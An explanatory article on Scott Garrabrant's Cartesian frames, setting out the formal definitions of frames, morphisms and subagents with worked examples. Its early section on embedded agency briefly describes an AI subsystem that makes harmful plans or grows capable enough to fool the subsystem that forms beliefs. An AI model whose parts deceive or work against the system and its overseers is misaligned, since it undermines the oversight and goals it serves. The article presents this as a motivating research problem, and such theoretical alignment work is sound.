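# Subagents in Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames: a formal account of when one agent is part of another

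## What is a Cartesian frame, and why would anyone need a definition of "subagent"?

A Cartesian frame is a mathematical description of an agent's situation, in which the agent and its environment together determine which of a set of possible worlds comes about. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of artificial agents, introduced frames in 2020 in a sequence of twelve posts. Much of the sequence concerns relations between agents, particularly the relation of a *subagent* to a larger agent. For example, a footballer is a subagent of the team. On Garrabrant's account, a person who has just bound herself by a promise is also a subagent of the person she was a moment earlier, when she had more options.

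### Where the agent ends

Most formal models of choice begin by separating the agent and its possible acts from everything else, and they keep that division fixed for the rest of the analysis. This causes no trouble when the question is whether somebody should carry an umbrella, but it is awkward for a company. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, point out that a corporation can count as a single agent, as a sales department and a finance department acting side by side, or as a crowd of individual employees. A personal assistant might be part of the sales department, and so of the corporation, without being part of finance. Someone using a fixed division can model the corporation or the assistant, but cannot state within either model that the corporation contains the assistant.

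The opening post of the sequence, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, criticizes traditional models in general for treating "agent" and "environment" as basic, with a stable flow of inputs and outputs between them, and for not allowing switches between different ways of dividing up the world.

The complaint grew out of earlier work on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the subject with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can keep a model of the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than it, so she cannot store a full model of it, and she is made of the same stuff as everything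 around her. The best theories of rational agency describe agents like Alexei. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, does reasonably well in every computable environment (under some assumptions) but is itself uncomputable, so it could not be part of any environment it considers.

Demski and Garrabrant split Emmy's difficulties into four overlapping problems. Two of them, decision theory and world-models, concern how she reasons, and the other two concern how agents relate to one another.

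*Subsystem alignment* is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against it. An agent that wants to save the world may set up a part of itself that only tries to make money, and that part may propose plans that make money but wreck the world. An agent can also produce such parts by accident, since any search through a rich enough space of possibilities may find something that itself optimizes. MIRI also describes a mind with one subsystem for forming beliefs and another for getting results. If the second becomes too capable relative to the first, it may try to fool the first.

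*Robust delegation* is the problem of handing over to a successor or a helper. MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (2018) describes an initial agent that decides exactly what its much more intelligent successor will be like, and asks how the initial agent can get the successor to pursue the initial agent's goals. A human building an AI system is in this position, as is an AI system designing a smarter replacement, or an agent wondering whether to trust its future selves.

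Garrabrant has remarked that his early drafts of the embedded agency material used the word "subagent" in the titles of both sections. The word fits the first problem naturally but seems odd for the second, where the successor may be more intelligent than the agent that built it. It seems less odd if we think about options instead of intelligence. The initial agent could have built many different successors, and each one is what remains after the agent has chosen to build it. To decide whether a part of an agent and an agent after a choice really fall under one concept, we need a definition of "subagent", and before that a way to describe two agents with different boundaries in the same terms.

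### A frame, and two buttons

Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and · is a function that takes one option from each set and returns a world. If the agent does a and the environment does e, the resulting world is a · e. When A and E are finite, the frame can be written as a matrix with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns, and worlds as entries. This matrix has the same layout as the normal form of a game, with worlds in place of the players' payoffs.

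The environment's "choice" is a figure of speech. It can stand for the weather, other people's actions, or whatever the agent is uncertain about.

A frame still draws a line between agent and environment. It is called Cartesian because it treats its agent as formally separate from the rest of the world and free to choose. This may seem a strange thing to offer Emmy, but the line is part of the frame, not the world. Many frames can divide the same W in different ways, and the mathematics is about how those frames relate.

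A small example, which Garrabrant (2020), in *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors*, uses for a different purpose, shows this at work. Two people, whom we can name Alice and Bob, each have a button that destroys the Earth. If either presses, the Earth is gone; if neither does, it survives. World 0 is the one without the Earth and world 1 is the one with it, so W = {0, 1}. Call Alice's frame C:

| C (Alice) | Bob presses | Bob refrains |
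|---|---|---|
| press | 0 | 0 |
| refrain | 0 | 1 |

Bob's frame is the same matrix with the names exchanged. But we can also treat the pair as one agent. Then both buttons are on the agent's side of the line, and the environment has only one option, which amounts to doing nothing. Call the pair's frame D:

| D (the pair) | the only option |
|---|---|
| both press | 0 |
| only Alice presses | 0 |
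| only Bob presses | 0 |
| neither presses | 1 |

The *image* of a frame is the set of worlds that appear in its matrix. Here Image(C) = Image(D) = {0, 1}, so the same worlds are possible in both frames, but the agents differ in what they can bring about. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* calls a set of worlds ensurable if some row lies entirely inside it, and preventable if some row lies entirely outside it. Alice can ensure {0} because her top row contains only 0s, but she cannot prevent it because both of her rows contain a 0. The pair can ensure or prevent {0}. Garrabrant presents the example as a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one member of a group can impose an outcome on all the rest.

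C does not represent whether Alice wants the Earth to survive, how likely she thinks Bob is to press, or what she will do. An Alice who would rather die than press has the same frame as an Alice who is about to press. Garrabrant deliberately set out to build a calculus of what agents *could* do, and left out utilities and predictions of behaviour, which could be added later.

### When two frames describe the same situation

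Three of the rows in D are identical. If two acts lead to the same world whatever the environment does, they are the same act for the agent's purposes, so Garrabrant and colleagues disregard duplicates when comparing frames. Two rows a and a′ are duplicates if a · e = a′ · e for every e, and two columns e and e′ are duplicates if a · e = a · e′ for every a. Merging all duplicates gives the frame's biextensional collapse, and Garrabrant notes in *Biextensional Equivalence* that the rows and columns can be merged in either order. Two frames are *biextensionally equivalent*, written C ≃ D, if their collapses are the same up to relabelling.

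Merging the pair's three 0 rows leaves a column with two entries, 0 and 1. Alice's matrix has no duplicates, so it is its own collapse. C and D are therefore not equivalent.

How much merging happens depends on how finely W describes things. If W instead had four worlds that recorded who had pressed, the pair's column would have four different entries and nothing would merge. We can return to W = {0, 1} by applying a function that sends three of the four worlds to 0 and the remaining one to 1. A function of this kind turns any frame over the detailed worlds into a frame over the coarse ones. Whether two agents have "the same" options therefore always depends on the level of description.

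The *dual* of a frame, written C*, swaps agent and environment, so e ⋆ a = a · e and the matrix is transposed. Alice's matrix is its own transpose, which fits Bob being in the same situation as her. D* is the single row (0 0 0 1), which collapses to (0 1). Its agent has only one option, so the environment determines the outcome.

The swap is formally symmetrical, but its meaning is less clear, as *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, another post in the sequence, acknowledges. The agent's possibilities are things it might choose, while the environment's may be things the agent merely doesn't know, and the dual exchanges the two.

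The most important frame for what follows is the *bottom frame*, written ⊥. Its set of agent options is W itself, and it has a single environment option j, with w ⋆ j = w, so its agent picks the world. Over W = {0, 1}, its matrix is the column 0, 1. The pair's frame D collapses to the same matrix, so D ≃ ⊥, which means Alice and Bob together have complete control over the only thing that W distinguishes.

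### Morphisms

To compare frames that are not equivalent, we need maps between them. A *morphism* from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions. One, g, runs forward from A to B, and the other, h, runs backward from F to E. They must satisfy

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and every f in F.

We can picture this as an interface that lets C's agent play D's game. C's agent picks a, and g translates it into an option for D's agent. D's environment picks f, and h translates it into an option for C's environment. The equation guarantees that we get the same world whichever matrix we look it up in.

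To define a morphism from Alice's frame to the pair's, let h send f, the only option in the pair's environment, to "Bob refrains", and let g send "press" to "only Alice presses" and "refrain" to "neither presses". The equation then has two cases: press · h(f) = 0 = (only Alice presses) ⋆ f, and refrain · h(f) = 1 = (neither presses) ⋆ f. If Bob refrains, each of Alice's options amounts to an option for the pair. No morphism can send "press" to "neither presses", because the equation would then require a 1 in Alice's top row.

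There is no morphism in the other direction. The function h would have to send both of Alice's columns to f, so g would have to send "neither presses" to a row of C containing only 1s, but Alice has no such row.

This suggests reading a morphism from C to D as a sign that D's agent is at least as strong as C's, as Garrabrant's talk *Cartesian Frames* (2020) does. That reading needs some care, because morphisms can run both ways between two frames. In a third frame, whose matrix is the single entry 0, the Earth is doomed and nobody has any say in it. One morphism goes from this frame to Alice's and sends its one option to "press". Another goes from Alice's frame to the doomed one, sending both of her options to its only option and picking out the column where Bob presses. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* discusses a pair of frames with this structure and explains that "stronger" covers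 both having more options and having fewer environments to worry about. These usually go together, but here Alice has more options and the doomed frame has fewer environments. A single morphism is therefore too weak a test for a subagent. Alice is not, in any useful sense, part of an agent that can do nothing, so Garrabrant's definition has to place a condition on more than one morphism at a time.

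Morphisms compose. Given one from C to D and another from D to a third frame, we apply the two forward functions in order and the two backward functions in reverse order to get a morphism from C to the third frame. Frames over W and their morphisms therefore form a category, which is a collection of objects with composable arrows between them. Cartesian frames are exactly *Chu spaces*, which mathematicians had long studied, partly for their use in giving a meaning to the formulas of linear logic. Garrabrant borrowed much of that logic's notation and says that a good deal of the early sequence consists of standard facts. The new name marks a new interpretation, in which rows are choices and columns are circumstances. This interpretation raises questions that people studying Chu spaces had less reason to ask.

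### Morphisms to ⊥ are columns

The definition of a subagent relies on the fact that the morphisms from a frame C to ⊥ correspond exactly to C's columns.

A morphism from C to ⊥ has a backward function h from {j} to E, so choosing h means choosing one environment option, e = h(j). The equation then becomes a · e = g(a) ⋆ j. Since w ⋆ j = w in the bottom frame, g(a) = a · e for every a, so e determines g. Conversely, any e in E gives a pair of functions that satisfies the equation. There is therefore one morphism for each member of E, even when two columns have the same entries.

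Alice's frame has two columns, so it has two morphisms to ⊥. The one for "Bob presses" sends both "press" and "refrain" to 0. The one for "Bob refrains" sends "press" to 0 and "refrain" to 1. Each morphism fully specifies how the world depends on Alice once Bob's behaviour is settled. The pair's frame D has one column, so it has one morphism to ⊥, which sends each of its four rows to the world that row produces.

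## What does it mean for one agent to be a subagent of another?

Alice's frame has two morphisms to ⊥, one for each thing Bob might do, and each describes how the Earth's survival depends on her. If Alice is part of the pair, her influence should run through the pair. Once Bob's behaviour is settled, whatever she does amounts to something the pair does, and the pair's act leads to a world. Garrabrant turned this idea into a definition in *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, the sixth post of the sequence:

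C is a *subagent* of D, written C ◃ D, if every morphism φ from C to ⊥ can be written as φ₁ ∘ φ₀, where φ₀ is a morphism from C to D and φ₁ is a morphism from D to ⊥.

The symbol ∘ stands for composition, with φ₀ applied first. Mathematicians say that φ *factors through* D. When C is a subagent of D, we call D a *superagent* of C.

Garrabrant acknowledges that this "categorical" definition isn't obviously connected to the everyday idea of a subagent. He values it for its elegance, but also gives two equivalent definitions. The *covering* definition is the easiest to use, and the *currying* definition is the easiest to understand in terms of agency.

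### Covering the columns

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). A morphism from C to ⊥ is a column e of C, and a morphism from D to ⊥ is a column f of D. Suppose we follow a morphism (g, h) from C to D with the morphism for f. The backward functions then take the bottom frame's single column to f, and f to h(f), so the composite is the morphism for C's column h(f). The column e therefore factors through D exactly when some (g, h) and some f give h(f) = e. This is the covering definition:

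Let C and D be Cartesian frames over the same world, with sets of possible environments E and F. C's agent is a subagent of D's agent, written C ◃ D, if for every e in E there are an f in F and a morphism (g, h) from C to D such that e = h(f). Here h is the part of the morphism that maps F to E.

We may use a different morphism for each column, and for the buttons we have to. The pair's frame has only one column, f, so any single morphism from Alice's frame to the pair's reaches only one of her two columns. Two morphisms are enough to cover both. The table gives the forward function g of each, with the column of Alice's frame that it covers at the top:

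| Alice's option | h(f) = Bob presses | h(f) = Bob refrains |
|---|---|---|
| press | both press | only Alice presses |
| refrain | only Bob presses | neither presses |

The left-hand map is a morphism because Alice's column for "Bob presses" contains only 0s, and "both press" and "only Bob presses" each give the pair a 0. The right-hand map is the morphism described earlier. Together, the two morphisms reach every column of Alice's frame, so Alice is a subagent of the pair. The same argument with the names swapped shows that Bob is too.

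The pair is not a subagent of Alice. No row of her matrix is all 1s, so there is no morphism from the pair's frame to hers, and the pair's column is not covered.

The covering test also shows that Alice is not a subagent of the doomed agent, whose frame has 0 as its only entry. A morphism runs from Alice's frame to the doomed one, but it reaches only the column "Bob presses". To cover "Bob refrains", we would have to match Alice's "refrain" with an option that yields 1, and the doomed agent has none.

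The doomed agent is a subagent of Alice because its frame is the one she has after promising to press. That promise removes the bottom row of her matrix, leaving (0 0), and the two identical columns merge into a single 0. If she promises to refrain instead, she keeps the row (0 1), and one morphism covers both columns by sending "refrain" to "refrain" and each of Bob's options to itself.

### A game over what the pair does

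We can also read the table of morphisms as a Cartesian frame, Z. Its rows are Alice's options, its columns are Bob's, and its entries are the pair's options, which serve as the frame's "possible worlds". Alice's and Bob's choices together determine which option the pair takes.

To get from joint acts to the fate of the Earth, we need an operation that Garrabrant introduced in *Functors and Coarse Worlds*. Take a frame D = (B, F, ⋆) over W and a frame Z = (Y, X, ⋄) over B, so that Z's entries are D's options. Then D°(Z) is the frame over W with agent options Y, environment options X × F, and the rule

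y • (x, f) = (y ⋄ x) ⋆ f.

We look up y and x in Z to find what D's agent does, then look up that result and f in D to find the world. The environment of D°(Z) consists of pairs because the smaller agent controls neither the rest of the larger agent, x, nor the larger agent's own environment, f.

The currying definition is then:

C ◃ D if C ≃ D°(Z) for some frame Z over D's set of options.

In the button example, D°(Z) replaces each joint act in the table with the world it leads to. "Both press", "only Alice presses" and "only Bob presses" become 0, and "neither presses" becomes 1. The result is Alice's original matrix.

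*Currying* means treating a function of several arguments as a function of one argument that returns another function. Something similar happens here, because what Alice does, what Bob does, and what the rest of the world does can be grouped in different ways. If we treat Alice and Bob together as the agent, we get the pair's frame, and if we then move Bob into the environment, we get Alice's.

*Subagents of Cartesian Frames* explains the definition with a football team. The rows of Z are a player's options, the columns are the ways the teammates might behave, and each entry is something the team does. Z is a zoomed-in picture of the player among teammates, and D°(Z) is the zoomed-out picture, where the player's environment also includes rival teams and referees. What the team does depends on the teammates as well as the player, so Garrabrant compares Z to a nondeterministic function from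 the player's options to the team's.

The Z for a commitment is much simpler. If Alice promises to refrain, the larger agent is Alice before the promise, and nobody else helps decide what that agent does. Z has one row, one column and one entry, "refrain". In general, the Z for a commitment has a row for each remaining option and a single column, where the entry in each row is that row's option. Both examples fit the description of an agent playing a game whose stakes are what a larger agent does, though only the football game has other players.

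### Why the definitions agree

The categorical and covering definitions are the same condition in different notation, because morphisms to ⊥ correspond to columns. Proving that the currying definition is equivalent to them takes more work.

Suppose C passes the covering test for D. We can build a suitable Z by taking C's options as its rows and every morphism from C to D as a column. The entry in row a and column (g, h) is g(a). A column of D°(Z) consists of a morphism (g, h) and a column f of D, and its entry in row a is g(a) ⋆ f. This equals a · h(f) by the equation for morphisms, so every column of D°(Z) is a copy of some column of C. Each column of C appears at least once because C passes the covering test, so merging duplicates gives C, up to equivalence.

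This recipe produces duplicate columns. There are twelve morphisms from Alice's frame to the pair's, because the pair has three interchangeable ways to destroy the Earth. Nine of the morphisms cover "Bob presses" and three cover "Bob refrains". D°(Z) therefore has twelve columns, nine with entries 0, 0 and three with entries 0, 1. Merging identical columns leaves Alice's two.

For the opposite direction, suppose C is D°(Z). Each column x of Z specifies what the rest of the team does, so fixing x gives a morphism from C to D. This morphism sends y forward to y ⋄ x and f backward to (x, f). As x varies, these morphisms reach every pair (x, f), and so every column of C. If C is only equivalent to D°(Z), it may contain extra copies of some columns. But whenever a morphism reaches one copy, we can redirect it to another and the equation still holds.

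### General properties

Every frame is a subagent of itself, since the identity morphism covers all of its columns. The relation is also transitive. If C ◃ D and D ◃ D′, every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D, and the resulting morphism from D to ⊥ factors through D′, so C ◃ D′. Equivalent frames are subagents of each other, so by transitivity we can replace either frame in C ◃ D with an equivalent one. Duplicate rows and columns therefore don't affect whether C ◃ D.

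The subagent relation is transitive. Alice bound by her promise to refrain is a subagent of Alice, and Alice is a subagent of the pair, so Alice bound by her promise is also a subagent of the pair.

The frame ⊥, whose agent picks the world, is at the top of the ordering. Every frame is a subagent of ⊥, because any morphism to ⊥ factors trivially through ⊥. More generally, let ⊥_S be the frame whose agent picks any world in a set S. Then C ◃ ⊥_S exactly when Image(C) lies inside S. Together with transitivity, this implies that every world in a subagent's matrix also appears in its superagent's matrix, which gives a quick way to rule cases out.

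The pair's frame is equivalent to ⊥, the universal superagent, so every frame over W = {0, 1} is a subagent of the pair, even the frame of a stranger with no button. The subagent relation compares what agents can bring about and doesn't require one to be a physical component of the other.

A powerless spectator can be a subagent too. Let 1_S be the frame with a single agent option and one column for each world in S. According to the comments under *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, 1_S is a subagent of C if and only if deleting every row of C that contains a world outside S leaves a matrix whose entries are exactly the worlds in S. For example, a spectator in a world where the Earth is certain to survive has S = {1}. This spectator is a subagent of the pair, because the row "neither presses" remains. It is not a subagent of Alice, because every row of her matrix contains a 0 and is deleted.

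A frame with no environment options is vacuously a subagent of every frame, because the definition requires every column of the subagent to be covered and such a frame has no columns. Garrabrant writes ⊤ for the one with a single agent option. If C is Alice's frame, then ⊤ ◃ C, although nobody would call ⊤ a part of Alice in the ordinary sense. This holds even though there is no morphism from ⊤ to C, since the backward function would have to send Alice's columns into an empty set.

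### Two agents, each a subagent of the other

Garrabrant found that two agents, C and D, can be subagents of each other without being equivalent. This may be surprising, since parts are normally smaller than wholes.

In his example, Alice may choose cake, choose pie, or let Bob decide. Write x for the world with cake and y for the world with pie:

| Alice | Bob picks cake | Bob picks pie |
|---|---|---|
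| choose cake | x | x |
| choose pie | y | y |
| let Bob decide | x | y |

The team of Alice and Bob picks a dessert, so its frame is a single column with entries x and y. Alice is a subagent of the team, with one morphism for each thing Bob might do. Letting Bob decide counts as the team picking cake under the morphism for "Bob picks cake", and as the team picking pie under the morphism for "Bob picks pie".

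But the team is also a subagent of Alice. One map sends the team's x to "choose cake" and its y to "choose pie", and another sends both of Alice's columns to the team's only column. The equation holds because neither Alice's cake row nor her pie row depends on Bob. In terms of commitments, Alice can promise not to let Bob decide. This deletes her third row and makes her two columns identical, and merging them gives the team's frame. The two frames are not equivalent, because Alice's has no duplicate rows or columns and is larger than the team's.

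The pair with the buttons avoids this because Alice cannot save the Earth without Bob's cooperation. In the dessert example, she can already secure either outcome by herself, so including Bob doesn't let her ensure anything new.

Garrabrant compares the third row to a *mixed strategy* in game theory, in which a player chooses between options at random. Bob is like a random bit that the environment has no access to. This led Garrabrant to conjecture, informally, that two finite frames are subagents of each other if and only if we can turn one into the other by something like adding and deleting mixed strategies for the agent.

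The conjecture fails for infinite frames. Garrabrant's counterexample has infinitely many columns. The first contains only z. Each of the others has one x and one y, in rows of their own, and z everywhere else:

| | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | z | x | z | … |
| row 2 | z | y | z | … |
| row 3 | z | z | x | … |
| row 4 | z | z | y | … |
| … | … | … | … | … |

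If the agent promises not to take row 1, column 2 keeps its y but loses its x. No column of the original frame looked like that, so the new frame isn't equivalent to the old one. If the agent then gives up row 2 as well, column 2 contains only z and merges with column 1, which leaves a copy of the original frame. A promise can therefore turn either frame into the other, even though the deleted rows were not mixtures of any others.

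Garrabrant knew of no mutual subagents that looked qualitatively different from these, but he said he had no good understanding of which frames are mutual subagents. So the relation orders agents by inclusion only if we count some visibly different agents as equal.

### One concept or two?

Garrabrant also makes a philosophical claim alongside the mathematical one. He thinks we should regard a member of a team and an agent after it makes a commitment "primarily as one concept", with two special cases, partly because the categorical definition is simple.

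The definition's simplicity is weak evidence for it, because it is short only for someone who already understands morphisms and ⊥. Its agreement with the currying definition is stronger evidence, because someone who had never heard of ⊥ could arrive at the idea of taking part in a decision about what a larger agent does. That idea fits the footballer directly. It fits the promise somewhat less naturally, since we have to treat the woman before her promise as the larger agent and the woman after it as the only player in a game over what her earlier self does. Garrabrant notes that this temporal reading is optional. Formally, a commitment is a deletion of rows, which can represent many situations in which nobody promises anything.

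Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, summarized the sequence at length for his *Alignment Newsletter* but left out the general definition of a subagent because he found it too unintuitive. He instead described two separate ways of dividing an agent, into members of a team and into alternatives among which a supervisor chooses. He liked being able to make "subagent" precise, and he thought the sequence did very well on one of his checks for foundational theory, which is whether someone can explain the key results without esoteric notation, although the general definition was an exception.

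This is one reader's reaction, and it is stronger evidence against the categorical wording than against the concept, since the table of joint acts for the buttons needs very little notation. Still, Shah could explain both special cases in ordinary language but saw no easy way to explain what they had in common. If most people already used "subagent" for a single idea, we would expect the general case to be easier to explain.

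A commenter on *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* with long experience of category theory asked why the definition doesn't use that field's standard notion of a part, the *subobject*. A subobject of D is, roughly, a frame C with a *monomorphism* into D, where two such frames count as the same if they sit inside D in the same way. The commenter worked out that a monomorphism between Cartesian frames is a morphism (g, h) in which g never sends two options to the same place and h reaches every column of C.

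Every subobject is a subagent, because a subobject has a single morphism that reaches all of C's columns, which is enough to pass the covering test. The converse fails because the covering test allows different morphisms to reach different columns.

Commitments meet the stricter condition. When Alice promises to refrain, g maps her remaining option to the same option in her original set, and h leaves Bob's options unchanged. The button-holder does not meet it, because h starts from the pair's single column and cannot reach both of Alice's. Giving the pair a second, identical column would not help, because the two copies would give the same outcome for every joint act, whereas Alice's two columns give different outcomes when she refrains. The same example shows that the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues misstates the covering definition when it describes it as the existence of one morphism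 whose h reaches every column. That condition is too strong, since under it Alice would not be part of the pair.

The comparison weakens the argument from simplicity, since the notion of a subobject is at least as simple and far better established. But subobjects capture only commitments, and the better reason to prefer Garrabrant's definition is that it also counts the button-holder as part of the pair. His definition also covers combinations of the two cases, such as an Alice who belongs to the pair and has promised to refrain. Someone who used subobjects for promises and a separate relation for teams would need a third relation to describe her, whereas Garrabrant's single relation covers this case by transitivity. In later posts, he formally separates the two kinds of subagent and proves that together they account for every case.

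## How does being bound by a commitment differ from being a member of a team?

Garrabrant says that an agent bound by a commitment has *fewer* options than the larger agent, while a member of a team has *less refined* options. When Alice promises not to press, she loses an option, and Bob can still do everything he could do before. When Alice and Bob count as a team, neither loses an option, but Alice controls only part of what the team does. She can press, but Bob's choice determines whether the pair's action is "only Alice presses" or "both press".

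### Deleting rows, or moving a choice into the environment

C is an *additive subagent* of D, written C ◃+ D, if there are sets X, Y and Z, with X a subset of Y, and a function f from Y × Z to W such that

C ≃ (X, Z) and D ≃ (Y, Z), with outcomes f(x, z) and f(y, z).

Garrabrant calls this the *committing* definition. Up to equivalence, both frames have the same environment and outcome function, so they differ only in the rows that D has and C lacks.

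His example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's move. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The worlds in this frame are Alice's payoffs:

| Alice | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| defect | 3 | 1 |

If Alice commits to cooperating, her frame becomes the single row (2 0). Here X contains only "cooperate", Y contains both of her moves, and Z contains both of Bob's.

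The larger frame can also come later. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver who can take the highway or a seaside road, and who then discovers a third road, through the countryside. Her old frame is an additive subagent of her new one, just as it would be if she had known all three roads and committed to not taking the third.

The definition for teams keeps every option but changes who controls it. C is a *multiplicative subagent* of D, written C ◃× D, if there are sets X, Y and Z and a function f from X × Y × Z to W such that

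C ≃ (X, Y × Z) and D ≃ (X × Y, Z), with outcome f(x, y, z) in both.

This definition is called *externalizing* because we get C from D by moving the choice of y out of the agent and into the environment. In the button example, X contains Alice's options, Y Bob's, and Z the single option of the pair's environment. The function f gives 1 if both refrain and 0 otherwise. Grouping x with y gives the pair's frame, and grouping y with z gives Alice's.

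Under the definition, C's matrix and D's contain the same worlds, namely the values of f. Merging duplicate rows and columns never removes a world, so a multiplicative subagent has the same image as its superagent. The Alice who has committed to cooperating has the image {0, 2}, and the uncommitted Alice has {0, 1, 2, 3}, so the first is not a multiplicative subagent of the second. Comparing images can only rule cases out, since a promise may remove an option without making any world impossible.

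Alice, who holds the button, is also not an additive subagent of the pair. The pair's frame has one column, and deleting rows doesn't change that, but Alice's frame has two different columns.

We can also state both definitions in terms of currying. A subagent of D plays a game whose outcomes are D's options. We wrote this game as a frame Z in the previous section, but we call it G here because Z is now a set. C is an additive subagent if we can choose a G with just one column, and a multiplicative subagent if we can choose a G that includes all of D's options. If we read G as Garrabrant's nondeterministic function from C's options to D's, it is deterministic in the additive case, because no teammates affect the result, and surjective in the multiplicative case, because it reaches every option D has.

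### Why "additive" and "multiplicative"?

The names come from two operations that combine frames. The *sum* C ⊕ D describes an agent that can choose any option available to C's agent or to D's agent. If C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), the agent's options in the sum are the disjoint union of A and B, so the numbers of options add. Each environment option is a pair (e, f), where e applies if the agent picks from A and f applies if it picks from B.

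We might expect the sum of an Alice committed to cooperating and an Alice committed to defecting to be the ordinary, uncommitted Alice. But the sum has four columns:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| defect | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Garrabrant calls the last two columns *spurious*. Bob cannot see Alice's move, so he can't copy or reverse it. The four columns would be correct for a game in which he could see it, and we can't tell from the two rows we started with which game is being played.

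The *tensor* C ⊗ D describes an agent that makes the choices of both C's agent, Alice, and D's agent, Bob. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, the seventh post in the sequence, compares it to an AI supervisor that controls a mining robot and a drilling robot at the same time. The combined agent's options are pairs (a, b) of one option from Alice and one from Bob, so the number of options is the product of theirs. The environment's options are the morphisms (g, h) from C to D*, where h maps each of Bob's options to an environment for Alice, and g maps each of Alice's options to an environment for Bob. The equation a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a) ensures that the same world results whether we start from Alice's frame or Bob's.

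The tensor of the two button-holders has two such morphisms. The first matches "press" with "the other presses" and "refrain" with "the other refrains", and gives the pair's column. The second sends everything to "the other presses", and gives a column in which the Earth is destroyed whatever Alice and Bob do. That column would belong in the frame if a third person also had a button. Alice's frame would look the same in that case, because it records only that somebody else may destroy the Earth.

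In another example from the same post, the problem comes from the level of description. Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to hold a party. If the worlds record everyone's vote, the tensor of Jack's and Kate's frames has two columns, one for each way Luke might vote, as it should. If the worlds record only whether the party happens, under majority rule, the tensor has six distinct columns. The extra columns fit a different voting system, in which a coin decides whether the majority rules or one of the three becomes dictator. Jack's and Kate's frames are each the same in both systems, up to equivalence, so the tensor includes every way of fitting them together.

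More detailed worlds would also fix the problem in the button example. If W recorded who pressed the button, there would be only one morphism from Alice's frame to the dual of Bob's, and the spurious column would disappear. More detail would not help with the prisoner's dilemma, because each payoff already identifies both players' moves.

The tensor can also have too few columns. It has none if one agent can ensure something that the other can prevent, because no world is consistent with both choices. This happens if we take the tensor of the pair with itself, since one copy could destroy the Earth while the other saved it. The tensor is meant for agents that don't overlap.

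Garrabrant deals with the spurious columns by allowing limited deletions. A *sub-sum* of C and D is C ⊕ D with some or none of its columns deleted, provided that the rows from A still give a frame equivalent to C and the rows from B still give one equivalent to D. A *sub-tensor* is C ⊗ D with some or none of its columns deleted, provided that we can still recover C by moving D's choices into the environment, and D by moving C's choices there.

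The four columns in the prisoner's dilemma have 16 subsets. Seven of them qualify as sub-sums, those in which all four payoffs still appear. The two-column frame we wanted is one of the seven, but so is the frame with only the two spurious columns. For the buttons, two of the four subsets qualify: the pair's own column, and both columns together. The other two contain no 1, so we could not recover Alice's frame from them. The limits stop us from deleting too much, but to single out the right frame we also need to know what the frames are supposed to represent.

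This is enough for a definition, because the superagent D is already given. C is an additive subagent of D exactly when D is equivalent to a sub-sum of C and some other frame, which Garrabrant calls a *brother* of C in D. C is a multiplicative subagent of D exactly when D is equivalent to a sub-tensor of C and some other frame, which he calls a *sister*. The brother of the Alice who has committed to cooperating is the Alice who has committed to defecting. The button-holder's sister is Bob, and a footballer's sister is the rest of the team.

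We can see why the committing definition agrees with this one by splitting D's options Y into X and the remainder. The sum of the two resulting frames has a column for every pair (z, z′) of environment options. If we keep only the pairs (z, z), in which the environment does the same thing whichever part the agent's choice comes from, we get D back. In the prisoner's dilemma, these are the two columns in which Bob's move doesn't depend on Alice's. For the externalizing definition, each z in Z gives one morphism, which specifies how x and y combine when the outside environment does z, and we keep only the columns of the tensor given by these morphisms.

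### The same distinction in terms of morphisms

*Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a list of the definitions in the sequence, gives five equivalent versions of "additive subagent" and six of "multiplicative subagent". The versions that use morphisms show most directly how each relation strengthens the general subagent relation.

For a subagent in general, every morphism from C to ⊥ must factor through D, and the morphism from C to D can be different for each one. The additive version almost swaps these quantifiers, requiring a single morphism φ₀ from C to D such that, for every φ from C to ⊥, there is a φ₁ from D to ⊥ with φ *homotopic* to φ₁ ∘ φ₀.

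Two morphisms (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) between the same frames are homotopic if (g₀, h₁), which combines the forward function of the first with the backward function of the second, is also a morphism. A morphism from C to ⊥ is a column of C, and two of these morphisms are homotopic exactly when their columns have the same entries. So "up to homotopy" in this definition means that φ₀ may miss a column if it reaches a duplicate of that column.

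Without this allowance, equivalent frames could give different results. The Alice who has promised to press has the frame (0 0), which is equivalent to the doomed agent's single 0. A morphism from the first frame to the second reaches only one of the first frame's two columns, but the two are identical. Garrabrant and colleagues also use homotopy to characterize equivalence, since two frames are biextensionally equivalent exactly when there are morphisms in both directions whose composites, in either order, are homotopic to the identity.

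In the prisoner's dilemma, one morphism is enough to reach both columns of the committed Alice's frame. It sends "cooperate" to "cooperate" and each of Bob's moves to itself. The button-holder needs two morphisms, because her columns are not duplicates.

The multiplicative version adds a second condition instead. C is a multiplicative subagent of D exactly when

C ◃ D and D* ◃ C*.

Garrabrant calls C a *sub-environment* of D, written C ◃* D, when the second condition holds. By the covering test, the first condition requires that the backward functions h of the morphisms (g, h) from C to D together reach every column of C. The second requires that the forward functions g together reach every row of D. The button-holder meets both, because the two morphisms in the previous section cover both of her columns and use all four of the pair's joint acts. The Alice who has committed to cooperating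 meets only the first, because no morphism can send her row of 2 and 0 to "defect", whose entries are 3 and 1.

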